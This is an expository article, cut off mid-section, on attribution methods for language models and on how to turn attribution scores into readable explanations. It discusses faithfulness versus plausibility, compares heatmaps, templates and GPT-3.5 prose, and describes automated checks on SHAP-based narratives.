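# Turning attribution scores into plain-language explanations of chatbot replies and summaries

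## What it means to put attribution scores into words

Attribution methods measure how much each part of an input influenced a machine-learning model's output. Most of the older ones target classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few categories, but researchers now also apply them to the language models behind chatbots and automatic summaries. The methods give a score to each word, sentence or document in the input. Specialists often display the scores as a heatmap, a copy of the text with the important words shaded. Laypeople find heatmaps hard to read, especially when the text is long, and Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, proposed translating the scores into ordinary sentences instead. The scores can already misrepresent the model, and translating them adds the risk that the sentences will misdescribe the scores.

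### From probabilities to scores

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the program picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of a whole response $R$ to an input $W$:

$$p(R \mid W) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid W, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

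The product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers usually work with its logarithm. An attribution score is a number for how much one part of the input raised or lowered the model's tendency to give a particular output. The simplest way to get one is to remove part $i$, leave everything else alone, and measure the change:

$$s_i = \log p(R \mid W) - \log p(R \mid W_{\setminus i})$$

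This is leave-one-out scoring. As a constructed example, suppose a model reads a news item of four sentences and writes the summary "The council will close a bridge with cracked supports." The scores (with natural logarithms) are these:

| Sentence in the news item | Score | Probability of the summary without it |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge. | 1.8 | falls to about a sixth |
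| Engineers found cracks in the bridge's supports in March. | 0.3 | falls by about a quarter |
| Shopkeepers have asked the council to keep one lane open. | −0.4 | rises by about half |
| A second inspection in May confirmed that the supports were cracked. | 0.1 | falls by about a tenth |

The negative score means that the shopkeepers' request worked against this summary. A one-sentence summary has little room, and the request competes for it.

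Deletion, the method in the table, has the advantage that its scores describe something a person can picture. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), like many other papers, says a passage influenced a response if removing it would substantially change the response. The drawback is that removing a passage can make the remaining text odd or change its meaning. *ContextCite* gives an example of three sentences in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, which changes one fact as well as removing another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that if training never included inputs with parts missing, the measured change may reflect how the model handles odd input rather than what the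 missing part did in the original. Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added, also depend on incomplete inputs.

Gradient methods don't remove any text, so they leave no gap in the input. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, and a gradient is the rate at which the output changes as those numbers shift by a tiny amount. One backward calculation yields the gradients for every input token at once, but it uses a lot of memory. Readers usually want to know what would have happened without a given sentence. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a gradient can show this only if the model behaves almost linearly between the input with the sentence and the input without it, which users can't easily check. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, takes gradients at several points on a path from a blank input to the real one.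 The version tested in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses twenty steps.

The cheapest scores come from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains several attention heads. While the model writes a token, each head gives every earlier token $i$ a weight

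$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is a vector for the current position, $\mathbf{k}_i$ a vector for the earlier token and $d$ their length. The weights sum to one and set the proportions in which the head mixes information from the earlier tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, caution that a large weight need not mean a large contribution to the output. In the *ContextCite* experiments, attention summed over all heads came close to the best method on the model Llama-3-8B and did badly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a reason and a repair. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about field goals in an American football report, one head put its weight on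 the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated text. So they learned a separate coefficient for each head from measured deletions. The combined score then did about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new response, at a fraction of the cost.

The choice of method also limits what anyone can truthfully write about the scores. Raw attention weights are never negative, and neither is the size of a gradient, which *ContextCite* uses as its gradient baseline. With either method, the shopkeepers' request could score low or high, but no score could show that it made the summary less likely.

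### Two steps, and three explanations of one summary

Feldhus and colleagues write the whole procedure as two functions. An attribution method $e$ takes the input $W$ and the model $m$ and returns the scores $S$. A verbaliser $v$ takes the input and the scores and returns text, $S_V$:

$$e(W, m) = S \qquad\qquad v(W, S) = S_V$$

The verbaliser may be a fixed template or a language model such as GPT-3.5. Either way, $m$ is missing from its arguments. Anything it adds to the numbers comes from the input text or from its own general knowledge, never from an inspection of the model whose output it is explaining. (A self-explanation, which a model writes about its own output, has no separately computed $S$ at all.)

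Here is one way to write up the table:

> Without the sentence about the vote, this summary would have been about one-sixth as likely. Without the shopkeepers' request, it would have been somewhat more likely. Removing either of the other two sentences would have made little difference.

This is dull but correct. It keeps the sign of each score and the rough sizes. A livelier verbaliser might produce this:

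> The model focused on the closure because the council had voted for it and local shopkeepers had pressed the council about the bridge.

Most people would probably prefer the second version, but it is false because it presents a score of −0.4 as a reason for the summary. An explanation is faithful to the scores if it reports them correctly. Feldhus and colleagues call this explainer-faithfulness and name two ways to break it, which are citing words as important that do not occur in the input and getting the direction of a score wrong. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that language models can over-interpret attribution results, omit causes or invent causes when they put the results into words. They recommend a verification step in any such system, which is feasible because the text can be compared with the scores.

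Checking against the scores does nothing for the next explanation:

> The model took its summary from the report of the vote. The cracks in the supports hardly mattered.

This matches the table, where the two sentences about cracks score only 0.3 and 0.1. But both sentences state the same fact, so if one is removed, the model can still read about the cracks in the other. Suppose that removing both lowers the summary's log-probability by 4.0, which makes it about 55 times less likely. Then the cracks mattered more than the vote did, but the scores don't show it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem whenever several passages repeat the same information, because the response changes only once all of them are removed.

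The explanation here is not faithful to the model, because it does not report what actually influenced the output. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as deletions, and set two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effects of those interventions to within a set tolerance. *Validity* requires the interventions to be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Leave-one-out scores agree perfectly with single deletions because they are computed from them. For deleting the two sentences about cracks together, however, they predict a drop of 0.4, while the actual drop is 4.0.

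On this view, the wording of an explanation matters as much as the method behind it. The dull explanation describes only the effect of removing one sentence at a time, so it remains true even after we learn what happens when two sentences are deleted together. Saying that a sentence "hardly mattered" is a stronger claim than leave-one-out can support. A careful verbaliser would therefore stay close to what was measured, even though fewer people would enjoy reading the result.

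### Convincing readers and informing them

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. The standard reference for the contrast with faithfulness is Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which criticized researchers for conflating the two. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. High ratings from readers are therefore evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none here. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation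 in NLP*, cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong. Their approach seems right, but it requires a measure of faithfulness, and Lyu and colleagues found no consensus on one in their review of more than 110 explanation methods.

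Simulatability is how well a reader who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. In the usual test, forward simulation, participants see the input and the explanation and guess the model's output. Researchers can also ask them what the model would do if the input changed. Someone who believed the lively explanation above would wrongly expect the summary to become less likely without the shopkeepers' sentence. Testing predictions can therefore reveal an error in an explanation that readers would rate as plausible.

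Success is harder to interpret, because an explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and would make better decisions as a result.

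### Support and influence

A reader who asks where a statement in a summary came from may want to know which source passages support it or which ones influenced it. A passage *supports* a statement if it shows the statement to be true, and *influences* it if removing the passage would change what the model writes. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call these corroborative and contributive attribution, and complain that researchers use the word "attribution" for both. Their examples of influence are mostly documents from a model's training data. *ContextCite* applies the distinction to the text a user supplies.

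*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a statement s as supported by a source P if an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The paper applies this test to dialogue and summaries. If a chatbot replies "he was 25 years old" to a question about George Harrison's first solo album, the hearer first works out who "he" is and which date is meant, then checks the completed statement against a source that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date. The test doesn't examine the model, so the result would be the same if a person had written the sentence.

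Influence depends entirely on the model. If the model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for support will find nothing, but a search for influence should find the misread passage, which is what someone correcting the error needs. A passage can also support the model's words but have little influence on them. In the bridge example, the sentence about the second inspection fully supports the words "cracked supports" but scores 0.1.

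A passage can also score low because the model had learned the fact in training and did not need the passage. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared the scores from four attribution methods before and after. The rankings of passages overlapped only moderately (0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). When they adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new, the labels were about as accurate as random guesses.

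Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, but that depends on what the score is meant to measure. If influence means the effect of removal, a passage that repeats what the model has learned had little influence, and its score should fall after the extra training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept the same behaviour in *ContextCite* as unintuitive but correct. A writer can then truthfully say "removing this passage would not have changed the answer", but calling the passage "irrelevant to the answer" may lead readers to overlook the best evidence available.

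Support and influence can also differ in summaries. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, so each has obvious support, but the model may have picked a sentence because of something elsewhere in the article. An abstractive summary, like the one about the bridge, uses new wording and may combine several passages in a single clause. Finding the support for that clause takes some work, and finding what influenced it is a separate task.

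### Why replies and summaries are harder to explain than labels

When a classifier marks a film review as negative, it picks one label from a short list, and a single probability measures how strongly it favors that label. A chat reply has no such number because the model makes a separate prediction for every token. Huang and Chan note that gradient methods must therefore compute scores at each step, and that noise can build up along the way. Earlier parts of the reply also become input for later ones. *ContextCite* gives the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source states the birth year, but the second sentence may not be attributed to any source, because it follows from the first.

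A request can also have many good answers, as with Worledge and colleagues' example of planning a fun weekend in San Francisco. An attribution score, however, is based on the probability of the exact words the model wrote. If deleting part of the input makes the model prefer "The bridge will shut because its supports are cracked", the score registers a loss even though the content is much the same. This problem hardly arises when the output is a label. It does arise in simulation tests, where someone has to decide how close a guessed summary must be to count as correct.

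Long inputs make attribution scores harder to compute. Leave-one-out needs a fresh run of the model for every part, and testing all combinations of parts is impractical for anything longer than a few paragraphs. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement often depends on only a handful of sentences, even in a long text. They delete random sets of sentences and fit a weighted sum to the results, and for one article of 98 sentences they needed only 32 such deletions. That still means 32 extra runs for one response, and the method requires the probabilities of the response, which some commercial services do not provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use only the text of prompts and replies. They train a second model to predict which prompt sentences go with which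 reply sentences, and use whole sentences because single tokens mean too little out of context. The scores then describe patterns in what the chatbot has written, and only indirectly the chatbot itself.

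## Describing highlighted words with templates and with GPT-3.5

Researchers first turned attribution scores into sentences for classifiers, where there is only one label to explain. The most thorough early attempt is the June 2023 workshop paper in which Feldhus and colleagues defined the verbaliser. It compares heatmaps with fixed templates and with text from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. GPT-3.5 and its error rates are long out of date, but newer systems still give word scores to a language model in much the same way.

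### How people read heatmaps

A heatmap shows the scores directly, but people may still misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how 50 crowdworkers interpreted heatmaps of 150 short sentences from online reviews. The participants believed that the shading showed how a model had judged each sentence's sentiment, and they rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was actually random, so anyone who rated words by color alone would have given long and short words the same rating.

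Color had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word gets a larger patch of color. The same shade got a lower rating in a longer sentence. Emotionally strong words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues explain this as substitution, where people who were asked what mattered to the model partly answered what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 and commented that it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

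A German study with a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. A third study, with 60 participants, used real scores from integrated gradients and found the word-length effect again. It also tested two corrections, bar charts and recolored words. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since every word gets a bar of the same width. Recoloring the words to cancel the predicted bias stopped ratings from drifting upward over the session, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other biases remained with both corrections.

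Neighboring words can also skew how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the main effects on Wikipedia sentences and then looked at pairs such as "New York". When the colors were random, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a dark but unrelated neighbor made a word seem less important. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) advises designers not to call saliency maps explanations, because participants did worse with them than with no explanation. Its texts had at most 175 words, and it notes that maps might help people navigate longer ones.

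Sentences avoid some of these problems. A sentence can name "New York" as one phrase and give short words as much prominence as long ones. But readers can still substitute their own opinion, and a sentence has to leave out most of the scores.

### A credit decision written up in 2018

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, had already tried templates on a refused loan. They trained a neural network on German credit data and scored the applicant's details with LIME, a method that runs the model on many slight variations of one case and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. A template then turned the scores into a description of all nine details in order of importance. The description began with the overall balance, 81% toward refusal and 19% toward approval, and included the statement that a current account in debit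 had "produced 40% of the whole decision".

The 40% is calculated correctly, since the current account's score is −0.409 and the absolute values of the nine scores add up to 1.033. But it is a share of the LIME scores, which describe a linear approximation to the network near this one applicant. "40% of the whole decision" sounds like a fact about the network itself. A template's wording can therefore overstate what the scores show even when every number is copied correctly.

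Thirty-nine people took part, 23 with the text and 16 with a plain table of the scores. Those with the text reported understanding the decision better (4.35 against 3.63 out of 5). On factual questions, they were better at recognizing that the decision had not been close, but worse at identifying which details had counted in the applicant's favor (0.64 against 0.90). This is probably because the text stated the overall balance directly, while the table put a minus sign in front of every detail that counted against the applicant. The table was also a weak baseline, since it printed scores to sixteen decimal places.

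This was a small study of a single decision, so the exact numbers don't matter much. Forrest and colleagues themselves thought the text overloaded readers by mentioning every detail, and recommended keeping only the important ones. That is easy enough with nine details, but a film review has dozens of words, many of which mean little on their own, and a program has to decide which to mention.

### Choosing phrases and filling in templates

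Feldhus and colleagues built a template verbaliser that makes this choice by searching the scores. It needs no training and no access to the classifier. The verbaliser slides a short window along the text and tries various filters at each position. A filter is a row of ones and zeros that keeps some of the words in the window and drops the rest.

They use two kinds of search. *Convolution search* tries the possible filters of ones and zeros, except those that keep no words, one word or all of them, so it can pair words that are near each other but not adjacent. *Span search* uses only filters with an unbroken block of ones in the middle, so it always returns a continuous phrase.

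As a constructed example, take a window of five words from a review that the classifier has labeled negative:

| | a | dull | and | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A convolution filter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A span filter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The convolution filter picks out "dull" and "lifeless", with an average score of 0.55. The span filter picks out "dull and lifeless", which reads better but averages only 0.4 because of the "and".

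Next the program selects the candidates that are salient enough to keep. It first computes a baseline, the average score of the top few percent of words in the text. The *weighted average* rule keeps a candidate if its score per word is above the baseline. With a baseline of 0.45, it keeps the pair but not the phrase. The *quantile* rule adds a second cut-off, based on how widely the scores in the text are spread. Feldhus and colleagues used the weighted average for film reviews and the quantile rule for news.

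The program then adds the five highest-scoring single words to the survivors and joins any that are next to each other into longer phrases. It keeps the candidates that account for the largest share of the scores and, if none qualifies, falls back on the best one. Finally it inserts them into a ready-made sentence, which in the example might read:

> The words "dull" and "lifeless" are most important for this prediction.

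The paper describes this method as faithful by design. That is fair for the choice of words, since the program can't cite a word that isn't in the text or mistake a low score for a high one. But some of the template sentences include the claim that the words "caused the model to predict this outcome" or that the model used them to make its prediction. The study's scores came from integrated gradients, which does not test what the classifier would do without a given word. The templates would be more accurate if they kept "most important according to the scores" and dropped the variants about causes.

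### Measuring how much a sentence covers

Since no readable sentence can report every score, Feldhus and colleagues measure how much of the total a text mentions. If $S$ is the full set of scores and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the scores of the words that the text $S_V$ mentions, then

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(S_V) = \frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

where $\lVert S \rVert$ is the sum of all the scores without their signs. Suppose four words have scores of 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation mentions the first two. Its coverage is

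$$\frac{0.6 + 0.3}{0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1} = \frac{0.9}{1.2} = 0.75$$

A text that listed every word would have full coverage but would be useless. An explanation with high coverage can also be wrong. A text that mentioned the first and third words would have a coverage of 0.67 even if it presented the third, with its score of −0.2, as a reason for the label. In their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues counted only positive scores, which raises the coverage in the worked case to 0.9 but ignores the evidence against the label.

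Longer phrases also include filler words such as "and", which take up room but add little to the total attribution score, so a text made of phrases usually covers less of that total than a list of the top five words. Feldhus and colleagues accept the lower coverage because they think phrases are easier for people to interpret.

### Giving the scores to GPT-3.5

Their other method prompts a language model. They put each word's score, rounded to two digits, in brackets after the word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". GPT-3.5 matched scores with the wrong words more often in an earlier version that listed the words and scores separately.

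The instruction then gave the label and included a request for GPT-3.5 to explain briefly, based on the scores, why the classifier had chosen it. It also included a warning that the scores had been computed after the prediction, so the classifier could not have used them. The instruction was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no sample explanations.

GPT-3.5 needed the label to write its explanations, but the study participants had to guess it. Feldhus and colleagues therefore removed the label from the finished explanations, along with closely related terms such as "finance" and "the economy" for business news. Removing these words can't remove every clue. One explanation they quote says of some words in a review that "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie", so readers can guess the label without seeing the word "positive".

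### What the readers made of the explanations

The classifiers were versions of BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Feldhus and colleagues selected 80 short reviews and 120 short news items. They deliberately included many texts that BERT had misclassified, which made up a quarter of the reviews and nearly half of the news items.

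Ten people took part, and seven of them judged each item. They saw the text with one explanation, guessed BERT's label, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7 for how helpful and how easy to understand it was.

| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | |
| Guessed BERT's label | 90.75% | 87.5% | 94.06% |
| Guessed it when BERT was wrong | 74.49% | 63.90% | 84.65% |
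| Helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| **News items** | | | |
| Guessed BERT's label | 79.83% | 79.50% | 77.60% |
| Guessed it when BERT was wrong | 70.17% | 69.37% | 64.53% |
| Helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| Ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

The reviews also had a fourth format, in which a separately trained model picked out the important words without scoring them. This format did worst or close to worst on every measure.

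GPT-3.5's explanations got the best ratings on both reviews and news, but they helped people predict the classifier's output better only on reviews. On news they came last by a small margin. The templates did not do especially well either. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that both kinds of written explanation are generally easier to understand than heatmaps, but templates were easier only on reviews and fell slightly behind heatmaps on news.

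No participants guessed BERT's labels without an explanation, so it is hard to tell how much each format helped. As a rough baseline, someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct label would have matched BERT on 75% of the reviews and 53% of the news items, because that is how often BERT was right. Participants comfortably beat this with all three formats. The same person would have scored zero on the items BERT got wrong, so the participants must have learned something from the explanations.

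They still did worse on those items, most of all on reviews. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to belief bias, which makes it hard for an explanation to convince people that a model chose a label they think is wrong. GPT-3.5's explanations were least affected on reviews and most affected on news, which is odd if their advantage came from describing the scores well.

A more likely reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes revealed that BERT had made a mistake. Without instructions to do so, the explanations cast doubt on the label for 11 of the 20 misclassified reviews (55%), but for only 23% of the misclassified news items. A reader who learns that BERT misclassified a review can tell which label it chose, because there are only two, whereas a news item still leaves three possibilities. If this is right, some of GPT-3.5's success on reviews came from comparing the label with the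 text, which it could have done without any scores.

Feldhus and colleagues also automated the test by training another language model, T5-large, to reproduce BERT's label from the explanation alone. It succeeded for 91.94% of news items and 94.26% of reviews with the templates, but for only 69.16% and 81.25% with GPT-3.5's explanations. They think this confirms their doubts about GPT-3.5's faithfulness.

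I would not put much weight on that gap.

The GPT-3.5 figures match 83 of 120 and 65 of 80, where 120 and 80 are the sizes of the human study's samples, which included many of BERT's mistakes. The template figures don't match any whole number of items out of 120 or 80, so they seem to come from a larger and presumably easier set. T5-large also got 92.58% on news from the original items alone, but only 70% when it saw GPT-3.5's explanation together with the original item. Bad explanations alone could hardly cause so large a drop.

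### What GPT-3.5 got wrong

The better evidence comes from reading the explanations. Feldhus and colleagues checked them by hand and found several kinds of error.

GPT-3.5's simplest error was to call the wrong words important. For one business item, it cited "group" and "growth", which had some of the lowest scores in the text. It also tended to leave out high-scoring words that people would not expect to matter, such as function words. This omission is serious because, if a classifier relies on "the" or a full stop, that is probably the most useful thing an explanation could reveal.

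GPT-3.5 also misread negative scores, which count against the predicted label whatever it is. When the label was "negative sentiment", GPT-3.5 often took negative scores as evidence for it, and in one explanation it wrote that BERT had predicted the label because of "high negative importance scores". It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the review explanations, but in all of the news explanations, where no label has "negative" in its name. Prompt wording such as "counts for" and "counts against", instead of plus and minus signs, might have prevented many of these errors.

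GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the text it was quoting. Most of these changes were harmless, such as correcting typos and capital letters or writing "unreliable" for "not reliable". But in one review it turned "good premise" into "bad premise", which reverses what the reviewer wrote. A program can catch such errors by looking up each quoted phrase in the original, though it would also flag the harmless changes.

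GPT-3.5 most often added outside knowledge. Ninety percent of the news explanations and almost half of the review explanations mentioned associations, such as a link between certain words and positive emotions. These associations are usually real, but it is unknown whether BERT relies on them, since GPT-3.5 was given only the text, the scores and the label. They are harder to check than misquotations because the scores contain nothing to compare them with.

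### Why people preferred the less faithful text

In a final questionnaire, eight of the participants rated statements about the explanations from 1 to 5. They agreed strongly that the summaries of the input (4.75) and the associations or context (4.50) that GPT-3.5 added were useful. They saw little use for numeric scores (2.38), which GPT-3.5 left out.

A template that lists "oil" and "supply" leaves the reader to work out what these words have to do with business. GPT-3.5 supplies the connection, usually the one the reader would have made. Schuff and colleagues found that people looking at heatmaps replaced the model's reasons with their own. A fluent explanation makes that replacement for them, and they have no way of noticing because it sounds right.

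The ratings give some support to this. When participants guessed the wrong label for a news item, they still rated GPT-3.5's explanation 5.10 out of 7 for ease of understanding, against 3.89 for the template, so they found the text easy to follow even when they hadn't learned from it what the classifier did.

Templates have advantages besides getting the words right. Participants found them more concise and less time-consuming (4.00 against 2.38), and an ordinary desktop processor can generate them for all 25,000 reviews in the test collection in under two minutes. But they are repetitive, and Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that templates alone would not satisfy laypeople. The study included no laypeople, since all ten participants had a background in computational linguistics, although they knew little about explanation methods. People without that background might find a bare list of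 words even less helpful, or trust a fluent paragraph even more.

For most purposes, combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. A program could choose the words and state the direction of each score, and a language model could add associations in a separate sentence, marked as general knowledge about the words. Readers would get the context they asked for and could still tell which part came from the scores.

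### Newer versions of the same step

Later systems have mostly kept the language model but tried to limit what it does. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, uses Llama-3.3-70B to describe word scores in prose. To avoid unfaithful explanations, it never prompts Llama for its own explanation of the classifier's decision. The restriction is sensible, but when Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 much the same task, it still added its own reasons.

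*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025) turns word scores into written warnings about phishing emails. A small relative of BERT decides whether an email is phishing, and LIME finds the words that most influenced the decision. Flan-T5-Small, a very small language model, then receives the words, their scores and the verdict in a prompt and writes a warning in plain language. Organizing the prompt around phishing tactics probably makes the warnings more useful, but LIME scores only words, so a warning that names a tactic goes beyond what LIME measured.

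A later study with a newer model than GPT-3.5 also found a preference for prose. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 online shoppers two side-by-side explanations of why a product review was genuine or fake. One highlighted words according to a classifier's attribution scores, and the other was a short text by ChatGPT 5.0. Participants favored the text for understanding, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions.

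But the text came from ChatGPT's own judgment of the reviews, not from the scores. Naveed and colleagues prompted it to reason with cues that ten people had mentioned in interviews, such as emotional tone and inconsistent language. They acknowledge this and argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful to the model. That may be true, but they also asked which explanation made "the AI's decision-making process more transparent". A text written to match how shoppers think can do well on that question even if it reveals nothing about the process.

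Two papers test accuracy with measures other than ratings. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that templates quoting the highest-scoring sentence helped a language model predict another model's answers more than a fluent rewrite did. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) checks whether a language model given a ranking of a loan applicant's details reproduces the same details in the same order.

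## Narrating a table of scores and checking the result

A table is easier to explain in words than a passage of text, and the explanation is easier to check. A model that predicts from a table whether a student will pass a course uses a fixed list of features, such as absences and past failures. Each feature has one score, so a program can compare a written explanation with the scores row by row. This is why the most developed checks on how language models put scores into words are for tables.

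The scores usually come from SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to predictions. If $F$ is the set of features and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the features in $S$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction weights each set so that the result is the average over feature orders that defines a Shapley value. All the feature scores add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

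Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story!*, gave GPT-4 tables of SHAP scores and asked for a short narrative about each prediction. Unlike a template, a language model used this way is supposed to suggest why a feature might matter as well as report that it did, so some of what it writes is not in the table.

### Rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, check a narrative by turning it back into a table. One language model writes about the four features with the largest scores. A second model, the extractor, receives the narrative and a list of features without their scores. For each feature in the narrative, it records

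- the *rank*, or place in the order of importance, ignoring plus and minus signs
- the *sign*, which is positive if the feature raised the predicted probability and negative if it lowered it
- the *value*, which is the student's own entry in the data (such as two failed courses), if the text gives a number.

An ordinary program then compares these with the original table. If the narrative mentions $n$ features, $r_j$, $s_j$ and $v_j$ are the extracted rank, sign and value of feature $j$, and a star marks the correct entry, the three agreement rates are

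$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[r_j = r_j^*] \qquad \mathrm{SA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[s_j = s_j^*] \qquad \mathrm{VA} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \mathbf{1}[v_j = v_j^*]$$

where $V$ contains only the features whose value the narrative states.

As a constructed example, suppose a model gives a student a 62% chance of passing, against an average of 70%. These are the four largest scores, and the remaining features add 0.02 between them:

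| Feature | Student's value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Courses failed before | 2 | −0.14 |
| Absences | 1 | +0.06 |
| Going out (scale of 1 to 5) | 4 | −0.05 |
| Family support (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0 | +0.03 |

The writer produces this:

> The model gives this student a 62% chance of passing. She has failed two courses before, which counts most against her and suggests gaps in her knowledge. She also goes out a lot, which leaves less time for study. Having only one absence helps, since it shows commitment. Having no family support lowers her chances.

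The comparison looks like this, with the narrative's version first and the table's second:

| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses failed before | 1 / 1 | − / − | 2 / 2 |
| Going out | **2 / 3** | − / − | not stated / 4 |
| Absences | **3 / 2** | + / + | 1 / 1 |
| Family support | 4 / 4 | **− / +** | 0 / 0 |

Rank agreement is 2/4, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place. Sign agreement is 3/4 and value agreement is 3/3. The rank error is much less serious than its score suggests, since absences and going out are almost tied (0.06 and 0.05). The formulas don't take the size of an effect into account, so the narrative would have lost no points for calling the two failed courses a slight disadvantage, as long as it still put them first.

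*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a later paper from the same group, counts an unstated value as correct instead of leaving it out. If the narrative above had said three failed courses, its value agreement would be 2/3 by the 2024 formula and 3/4 by the 2026 one, so the two papers' rates are not strictly comparable.

The method depends on the extractor reading the narrative correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by shuffling the scores in 60 tables before the writer received them. The extractor, GPT-4o, found errors in all 60 resulting narratives. It also flagged 8 of the 60 narratives that members of the research team wrote. Seven of those were wrong or ambiguous, which leaves one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. These results are encouraging, but a shuffled table usually produces several errors and the extractor had to catch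 only one, so the test is less informative about how often it would miss a single wrong sign.

Four language models got 82% to 93% of ranks and 96% to 99% of signs right when their instructions stressed rank and sign. They got only 64% to 80% of ranks and 77% to 92% of signs right with a short prompt containing the same data. The researchers' own narratives had about 97% of signs right, slightly below three of the four models.

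### Reasons that aren't in the table

The example narrative gives three reasons, none of which comes from the scores: failed courses suggest gaps in knowledge, going out leaves less time for study, and few absences show commitment. The extractor therefore uses a fourth field, for assumptions, to restate each reason as a general claim that someone could check without reading the narrative.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried to check the assumptions automatically, using perplexity. This measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

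$$\mathrm{PPL} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

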